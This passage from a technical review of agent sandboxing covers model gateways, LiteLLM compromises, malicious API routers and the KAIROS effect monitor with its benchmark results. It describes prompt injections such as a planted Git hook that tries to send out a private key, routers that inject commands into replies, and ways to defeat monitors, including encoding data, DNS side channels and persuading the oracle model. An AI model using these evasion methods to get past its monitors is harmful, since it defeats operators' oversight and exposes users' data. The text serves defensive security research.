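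| (c) A gateway passes only model queries | The provider's servers, in about 20 prompts | The provider and the gateway's operator | The shop's budget for model queries, at up to $7.50 per copy of the file plus the replies |
| (d) A local model has no outside path | The shop's model server, in memory and perhaps in logs | Whoever runs that server | The server's time, but no provider's bill |

Replacing the credentials stops the file from going directly to the attacker. But if the gateway still allows requests to every endpoint, the file goes into storage that other sandboxes may share. An attacker who controls a second sandbox behind the same gateway might be able to use the file from there, because the gateway will supply the shop's key for that sandbox's requests too. The script could also delete the shop's stored files or start other paid work that the key allows. If any endpoint can publish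 a file or send it to an outside address, the attacker can still get the data.

A gateway that passes only model queries blocks these operations. The emails still reach the provider, and its retention rules apply to them. The attacker needs another way to read them, which web tools run by the provider could supply. The gateway also needs a spending limit in addition to a list of endpoints, because a script that sent the file to the expensive model 100 times would cost $750 for the input alone.

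The local model protects the emails best, provided that it really is local. NVIDIA combines a model server on the operator's own hardware with a network policy that blocks outside model hosts. The policy is necessary because a local server doesn't stop a guest from contacting a cloud provider. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, also offers cloud-hosted models, which it marks with a suffix on the model's name. An operator who selected one of those would send the emails to the cloud through a server that looks local. If the gateway runs on a remote machine, the address that OpenShell provides for the host leads to that machine, not to the user's laptop.

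To run a model locally, the shop has to buy or rent suitable hardware, and a hostile script can slow that hardware down for everyone else who uses it. For tasks that need a provider's model, a gateway that allows only model queries is probably the best remaining choice.

### What a gateway concentrates

A gateway collects keys that would otherwise be in many places, and it can read every prompt and reply. An attacker who takes it over gets all the keys at once and can read the prompts and replies too. Several incidents in 2026 involved LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway to more than 100 model providers.

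On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the code searched for environment variables, login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, then sent what it found to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, points out that installing the second version was enough to start the theft.

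LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, but it advises anyone who installed the software during a period of more than five hours to check their systems. It believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in its release process. The attacker appears to have bypassed that process by using a maintainer's account to publish directly to PyPI. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected because the image specifies exact package versions. LiteLLM has since rebuilt its release process and begun signing its images.

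The attack affected more than gateways, because many programs use LiteLLM as a library. Some developers may have installed it without knowing, because another package required it. But malicious code can steal the most keys from a gateway. A network filter around the gateway could have stopped the transfer by allowing connections only to the model providers. That filter wouldn't have protected other machines that ran LiteLLM without a filter of their own.

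Other faults were in LiteLLM's own code. OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) describes one that defeats the purpose of replacing credentials. Any user with valid access to the gateway could redirect a model query to a server of their choice, and the gateway would attach the provider's key. A sandboxed guest with a gateway token has such access, so it could have the key sent to an attacker's server even though the key never enters the sandbox.

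*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) traces this fault to a blocklist that omitted some dangerous settings and ignored settings nested inside others. It is safer to take the destination only from the operator's configuration, as OpenShell does. Hawk's Middleman adds a separate list of the hosts that may receive each key. LiteLLM's developers released fixes in August 2026. Anyone who ran an affected version with users they didn't fully trust should also replace the provider keys, because updating doesn't protect keys that have already leaked.

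Callers without any access could exploit another fault. Averlon's *CVE-2026-42208* explains that the gateway inserted the text of a caller's key directly into a database query when checking the key. An attacker could therefore write a "key" that the database treated as part of the query. The fix, which is standard for this kind of mistake, was to pass the text to the database separately from the query.

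Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three flaws that, exploited in sequence, let an ordinary user become an administrator and then run code on the gateway's server. According to The Hacker News (2026), the first was that when a user created a key, LiteLLM stored the list of functions requested for it without checking whether the user's role allowed them. The last involved a feature that runs custom code on the server. Someone who exploited all three could obtain all the provider keys and read the traffic. Version 1.83.14 contains all the fixes.

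Even after these incidents, it still makes sense to keep the keys in the gateway rather than in the sandboxes. The operator already assumes that code in a sandbox may be hostile, so a key there is exposed from the start, whereas an attacker has to find a fault in the gateway to reach a key held there. But the incidents are a reason to make the gateway smaller. A guest needs model replies but doesn't need to create user accounts or run custom code on the server, and leaving out those features gives an attacker less to work with. Giving each project its own key and spending limit also reduces the loss if someone breaks in.

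### Routers that change the reply

Many developers use a third-party gateway, often called a router. A router may be cheaper than direct access, offer many models under one key, or work in places where a provider restricts its service. The router decrypts each request and sends it to the provider over a second encrypted connection. Encryption protects the data from outsiders on both connections, but the router can read all of it.

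Most sandbox designs assume that model replies arrive unaltered from the provider, and a router between the host and the provider weakens that assumption. A host that connects directly to a provider can verify that the provider sent the reply, but a host that connects through a router can verify only that the router sent it. The router might alter a command in the reply, and the agent would run the altered version as if the model had proposed it.

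Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested how often this happens. They bought access to 28 routers and collected 400 free ones from public communities, then sent a sandboxed agent's traffic through each. Nine routers, one of them paid, inserted malicious code. Seventeen used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted in the traffic, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted account.

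Nine of 428 is about 2%, but this rate doesn't describe routers in general. As Crosley notes, most of the sample came from Chinese-language markets and communities, and the study left out enterprise services. The tests could also have missed some malicious routers. Two of the nine hid their behaviour in ways that an ordinary trial would probably have missed. One acted normally for the first 50 requests, and the other altered replies only for agents that ran commands without approval on projects in two programming languages.

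A developer may also use more routers than they know about, because they configure only the first connection and one reseller can buy access from another. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoy routers, which soon began receiving other people's traffic. This traffic included 440 sessions of the Codex coding agent and 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking the user, so a simple change to a reply could have been enough to take control of it.

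Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested how agents handle altered replies by running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode through their own router with 400 malicious changes. The changes were of four kinds and varied in subtlety. The crudest replaced the whole reply with a harmful command. Others added a command to a genuine reply or rewrote the explanation so that the command seemed to belong. Without extra protection, none of the agents stopped any of the four kinds.

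That result is not very surprising, because the agents received only the altered reply, had no original to compare it with, and normally run the commands in a reply. The harm depends on where the commands run. An altered command in a sandbox has the same limits as any other hostile code there, but on a developer's own computer it has the developer's rights.

### Checking a reply without the original

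The simplest defence is to connect to the provider directly, or through a gateway that the operator runs. Where this isn't possible, a host can refuse commands that download from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. Crosley reports that in Liu and colleagues' tests, this rule blocked every sample of the two ordinary kinds of attack and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. But when an attacker designed the commands to get around the rule, for example by hosting harmful code on an approved domain, all of them got through. As in Cowork, an allowlist of domains doesn't determine who controls the content on them.

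Liu and colleagues also tested a program that flags unusual commands. It caught 89% of the plain alterations and about half of the subtler ones, but wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless commands. A log of all replies can help the operator work out after an attack which sessions and credentials an untrustworthy router handled, though it can't prevent the attack. Fu and colleagues likewise found that allowlists and review by a second model gave only partial protection.

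A stronger remedy would be for the provider to sign each reply. The signature would cover the model's name, the tool call with its arguments, and a random value from the client's request. The random value would stop a router from reusing an old reply. The client would check the signature before running anything. A router could still refuse to deliver a reply, but it couldn't change a command or pass off a cheaper model as the one the client had paid for. Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that offered this. A gateway that converts replies between formats would also have to deliver the signed original. Signatures wouldn't protect secrets in the request, since the router reads those before the provider receives them.

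Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, present AEGIS, a design that protects both directions without the provider's help. The part of the router that handles prompts and replies runs in an enclave, an area of memory that the hardware shields from the rest of the machine. Before sending a prompt, the client uses attestation to check that the enclave is running the expected code. That code forwards the data unchanged and can send it only to destinations fixed in advance. The rest of the router chooses accounts and counts usage without access to the text.

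The code that handles the text is 851 lines long, which brings it much closer to meeting Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse completely. AEGIS adds about six milliseconds to each request. Attestation proves which code is running but not that the code is safe, so somebody still has to read it. When Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in the code, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten. The design assumes that the hardware works as promised, and it doesn't hide the length or timing of messages.

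AEGIS protects the conversation better than it protects the keys. The untrusted part of the router supplies the provider's key to the enclave, so malware on that machine could still steal the key, as the malicious LiteLLM packages did. AEGIS also forwards requests faithfully even when they come from a hostile guest. An operator who pairs such a router with a sandbox still needs a broker in front of the router to limit the guest to model queries and remove provider-run tools. The broker can then check the enclave and send it the approved request.

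## KAIROS: checking effects where they leave the virtual machine

A broker can't limit a coding agent to model queries, because the agent also has to edit files and contact websites. An injected instruction can make the agent misuse those permissions without exceeding them. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for this situation. It runs on the host, treats the whole agent as an opaque guest, and checks what crosses the edge of the guest's virtual machine. The agent needs no changes, so the method also works with closed-source products.

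### Tool calls and scripts look the same

Three channels connect the agent to the outside. The file channel gives the agent access to the user's working directory. The network channel sends the agent's traffic to the host, where a proxy decrypts it and passes it on. The control channel brings in the user's task and returns the agent's answer. The monitor records each message as an event, with its channel, direction, operation, content, and the file or address concerned.

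The mail-order shop's agent could issue a refund by calling a refund tool, running a shell command, or writing a script that contacts the payment service. All three send the same kind of network request, so the monitor checks them the same way. Unlike Inspect's approval check, KAIROS therefore also covers the calls a script makes, as long as they leave the virtual machine.

However, the event doesn't show what the action was for. A monitor that handles tool calls receives the name `issue_refund` and a field called `amount`, so an operator can easily forbid refunds above $100. At the edge of the virtual machine, the same refund is a POST request with some text in it. Hempel and colleagues call this loss of information the semantic gap. Their policy can refer only to a path or destination and to the values an effect carries. An operator could configure the proxy to read the payment service's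 format, but would have to do so for every service the agent uses.

### Confinement and authorization

An effect is an outgoing action, such as a file write or a web request, that becomes visible outside the virtual machine once the monitor releases it. Confinement means that every effect passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before its release, and nobody outside observes a refused effect. Authorization means that the monitor releases only proper effects.

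Confinement would hold even if the monitor released everything and the agent were completely hostile. Authorization depends on the operator's rules and on judgements about what the user wanted, so Hempel and colleagues can only measure how well it works. They count an effect as unauthorized if an untrusted source supplied a value that steers it, such as the recipient of a payment, or if it sends data to a destination that shouldn't receive it.

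### Release, refuse or defer

The operator writes a short policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. If an explicit rule forbids an effect, the monitor refuses it. Otherwise, the monitor checks where the steering values came from and whether the destination may receive the data. It releases the effect if both checks succeed, and defers the decision if either fails. For example, it would release a request that sends public data to an address in the user's task, but defer the same request if the address came from an email.

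The monitor can't follow a value through the agent's model, so it compares text. A steering value counts as trusted only if it matches a value from the task or another trusted source, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. For sensitive data, the monitor searches the whole effect for any matching piece. This search is broader because missing a secret could release it, while missing a trusted value only causes a deferral.

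A decision oracle, which can be a person, another policy program or a language model, decides the deferred cases. In the tests, the oracle was a separate language model that had no tools and received the task, the policy, the record of events and the origin of each value. The oracle can't override a refusal by the policy, and the monitor treats a failed or unreadable answer as a refusal. But the oracle has to read some untrusted text to judge an effect, so an attacker can use that text to try to persuade it.

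### Holding effects while the agent continues

The monitor applies a deferred file change to a separate layer that only the agent can use. The user's real folder stays the same until the monitor commits the change, so programs on the host can't run the new file before then, as they could with a live shared folder. The proxy holds requests that only send data and gives the agent a stand-in reply. When a request fetches data, the agent needs the real reply, so the oracle has to decide before the request goes out.

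The prototype can hold only one group of effects at a time. When another effect needs to be held, the oracle must first decide on the open group. If the oracle refuses, the monitor discards the changes and notifies the agent, but it can't erase the stand-in reply from the agent's memory because it has no access to the agent's internal state.

Other systems hold effects at the point where the agent's framework runs a tool. Holding them matters because, as *Atomix* (2026) points out, restoring an agent's memory doesn't recall an email or cancel a booking. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds outward actions until it can check the whole task, including how each result came from earlier ones. In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14. Cordon can follow a secret into a summary that no longer contains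 the original words, which KAIROS's text matching would miss. But Cordon covers only the tools that the framework handles, while KAIROS also covers scripts that bypass them.

### A planted commit hook

Hempel and colleagues describe an agent that sets up a code repository for a user, Alice, using an online guide. An attacker, Eve, has added an instruction to the guide to install a Git hook that runs before each commit, and the agent follows it. Many legitimate projects also use such hooks, so a monitor that always blocked them would disrupt ordinary work, but releasing this one would put Eve's code in Alice's repository.

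KAIROS defers the write by putting the hook into the separate layer, and the agent continues with its task. When the agent makes a commit, the hook runs inside the virtual machine and tries to send out Alice's private key. The policy refuses that request. The oracle now has evidence of what the hook does, so it refuses the hook too, and the monitor discards the hook before it reaches Alice's real folder.

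The outcome depends on an explicit rule against sending the key, since the policy refuses an effect outright only when such a rule forbids it. It also depends on the hook acting during the task. If the hook did nothing until Alice's next commit on her own computer, the oracle would have to judge it at the end of the task from its text and the guide. Alice should therefore still read any hook that the monitor releases.

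### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, has 97 user tasks and 629 injection cases in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office applications. Hempel and colleagues compared KAIROS with five other defences on this benchmark, using OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 as the agent. Spotlighting marks outside text as data, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's task after it. The PI detector is a model trained to recognize injections. Progent uses a language model to derive limits on tool calls from the task. CaMeL turns the task into a program and restricts where data may flow in it.

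| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Spotlighting | 49.2% | 81.7% | 54.2% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 44.6% | 87.6% | 63.7% |
| PI detector | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| KAIROS, strict version | About the same as KAIROS | 42.7% | 34.7% |

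Hempel and colleagues rank the defences by the share of tasks completed when there is no attack, multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. KAIROS scores 0.851 × 0.973 = 82.8%, ahead of Progent's 69.2%. CaMeL scores 37.9% because it completes few tasks, but an operator who can't tolerate even a few successful attacks might still prefer it.

On ordinary tasks, KAIROS's gain over the undefended agent is only a few tasks, and each configuration ran once, so it doesn't show that KAIROS makes agents more capable. The gain under attack is larger. An agent that follows an injection often abandons the user's task, and KAIROS's refusal notice includes an instruction to resume it.

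The strict version refuses everything the policy would defer. It stops about as many attacks as the full system but completes half as many ordinary tasks. The policy therefore provides most of the security, while deferral and the oracle make the system usable. In the runs without attacks, the policy released 83% of effects on its own, and the oracle wrongly refused only one of the rest.

KAIROS also reduced attack success with two open-weight agent models, from 28.3% to 1.3% with Qwen3.6-35B and from 32.3% to 2.4% with Llama-3.3-70B. Newer models resist more injections without help, so KAIROS would probably prevent fewer attacks on them.

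### What the simulated tools leave untested

AgentDojo's tools are objects in memory, so these tests had no virtual machine boundary. An adapter turned each tool call into an event for the monitor. The policy also specified, for each tool, whether its action was reversible and which argument contained the destination. This gave the monitor some of the information it would lose in real use. The results are therefore better evidence about the policy and the oracle than about how well KAIROS handles the semantic gap.

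In another respect, the tests were harder than real use. The policies contained no rules that refused effects outright, because Hempel and colleagues didn't want their knowledge of the attacks to improve the results.

A more realistic test would use actual commands. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has agents run shell commands in Docker containers, with 40 tasks and 56 attack scenarios. Automatic checks found that 15.4% of attacks succeeded across 19 models. But some attacks, such as creating an administrator account, can take place entirely inside the container. KAIROS ignores changes to the guest's own temporary state, so a fair test of KAIROS would count only attacks whose effects leave the container.

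### Open-ended tasks and an adaptive attacker

AgentDojo favours defences that make an agent stick to its original plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to plan as it goes. They built 60 tasks that all require this, with an average of about seven steps. The material the agent reads in these tasks also contains helpful instructions, such as a request to log in before paying, so a defence can't ignore every instruction from outside.

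With GPT-4o as the agent, KAIROS reduced attack success on this benchmark from 37.8% to 1.7%. The defended agent completed 51.7% of ordinary tasks, close to the undefended agent's 53.3%, but under attack it completed only 37.1%, compared with 55.5% without KAIROS. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. Later steps often need the result of an effect the monitor is holding. Releasing an effect also doesn't make its values trusted, so the monitor holds the next effect that uses them.

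*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the third benchmark, tests an adaptive attacker by using a language model to rewrite injections according to how often they succeed. After six rounds of rewriting, attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded in 8.8% of cases with KAIROS, 7.7% with Progent and 52.4% without a defence. The combined scores, 59.6% for KAIROS and 58.3% for Progent, are too close to show which defence is better.

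The remaining attacks succeeded mainly when the user told the agent to follow a document. If the shop's owner asks the agent to follow a supplier's letter, for example, the oracle can't easily determine whether the owner wanted a payment requested in it. Ma and colleagues found the same weakness in other defences.

Their attacker knows neither the task nor the defence, while Hempel and colleagues' threat model assumes an attacker who knows the design, the policy and the oracle. Such an attacker might succeed more than 8.8% of the time. According to Ma and colleagues, attackers with access to a model's weights and full knowledge of its defence have achieved success rates above 90% against many published defences.

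### Time and tokens

Hempel and colleagues found that, on the real file and network channels, the monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request. These delays are tiny compared with a model's response time, but they would add about three minutes to a software build with 100,000 file operations in the working directory.

The oracle's model calls increased token use by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack. CaMeL's developers report about 2.8 times the input tokens of an ordinary agent. A person acting as the oracle would save tokens but might delay the agent much more.

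### Assumptions about the guest

Confinement works only if the virtual machine, host and monitor are sound. Hempel and colleagues don't consider escapes from the virtual machine or attempts to make the system unavailable. They also assume that the guest has no other way out, including hidden signals such as the timing of permitted requests. Confinement would fail if the guest could send DNS lookups around the proxy, as code in Amazon's AgentCore could.

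Authorization also requires that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise data. Suppose a hostile agent encodes the shop's customer list and sends it to a destination that the policy trusts. The monitor would find no matching text and release the request. Confinement would still hold, because the request passed through the monitor, but the customers' data would have leaked. This assumption excludes a plausible attack, because an attacker could inject an instruction to encode data.

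The agent's credentials also stay inside the virtual machine, exposed to a hostile guest, as in the design that *Coding Agents in KVM* describes. They are on the guest's own disk, which the monitor doesn't cover, so the monitor may not detect them in an outgoing request. The proxy already decrypts traffic, so an operator could have it add the real keys to outgoing requests, as Hawk's proxy can.

### The provider counts as inside

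KAIROS treats the agent's model as part of the guest, even when the model runs on another company's servers. The proxy decrypts and logs requests to the model provider, then releases them without applying the policy. The claim that no unchecked effect leaves the virtual machine is therefore true only if prompts don't count as effects. Hempel and colleagues make this exception so that agents can use frontier models, and they assume the provider doesn't collude with the attacker.

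An honest provider can still store a file in an attacker's account, as the Files API reports showed. Hempel and colleagues don't describe any check on which account or operation a provider request uses. If the proxy recognizes provider traffic only by its address, it would release such an upload as internal traffic. An operator could have the proxy check the account and operation of each request and remove provider-run tools such as web search.

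The log needs protection too, since it contains everything the agent sends to its model. In the main tests, the agents reached their models through OpenRouter, so the prompts also passed through that router. Xie and colleagues' AEGIS could keep a router's operator from reading the prompts, but it assumes that the provider and the model are honest.

### If the provider were outside

If an operator dropped the assumption, the system would need little new protection against model replies, because confinement already accounts for a hostile model. Prompts would be the main problem. The policy would have to treat the provider as an outside destination and specify which data it may receive.

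An agent usually resends the conversation with every model query, so once it had read a sensitive file, its later queries would normally contain text from that file. If the provider wasn't cleared to receive the text, the monitor would defer each query, and the agent would have to wait for the oracle's decision because it needs the model's reply. A release covers only one effect, so the same text would need another decision in the next query. If the oracle refused, the agent would stop. The operator could instead clear the provider, but would then be trusting it with that data again.

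To get a decision from the oracle, the host sends it the record of events and the relevant content. If the oracle were cloud-hosted, its provider would also receive the same sensitive text. To avoid this, the operator would need to run the oracle locally, which seems feasible because mid-sized open-weight models worked well in this role on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

The simplest solution is to run the agent's model inside the virtual machine as well. Hempel and colleagues say this removes the need for the assumption. The operator then needs suitable hardware and can use only the models that run on it.

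*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use a cloud model that may be hostile. In its system, TACIT, the agent writes its actions in the programming language Scala. When the code opens a secret file, it receives the text in a wrapper. The compiler allows only functions without outside effects to process the wrapped text. The code can also send the text to a trusted local model, whose answer stays wrapped. The user can read the real result, but the cloud model receives only a placeholder.

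In 131 trials with each of two cloud models, no secret appeared in the agent's output. Without the wrapper, the output contained no secrets in 98.5% of trials with one model and 91.6% with the other. TACIT's guarantee doesn't cover outside programs that the code starts, or hidden signals such as timing.

KAIROS can't wrap data this way because an unmodified agent reads files as plain text and builds its own prompts. An operator who wants to use such an agent with an untrusted cloud provider should keep sensitive files out of the virtual machine.
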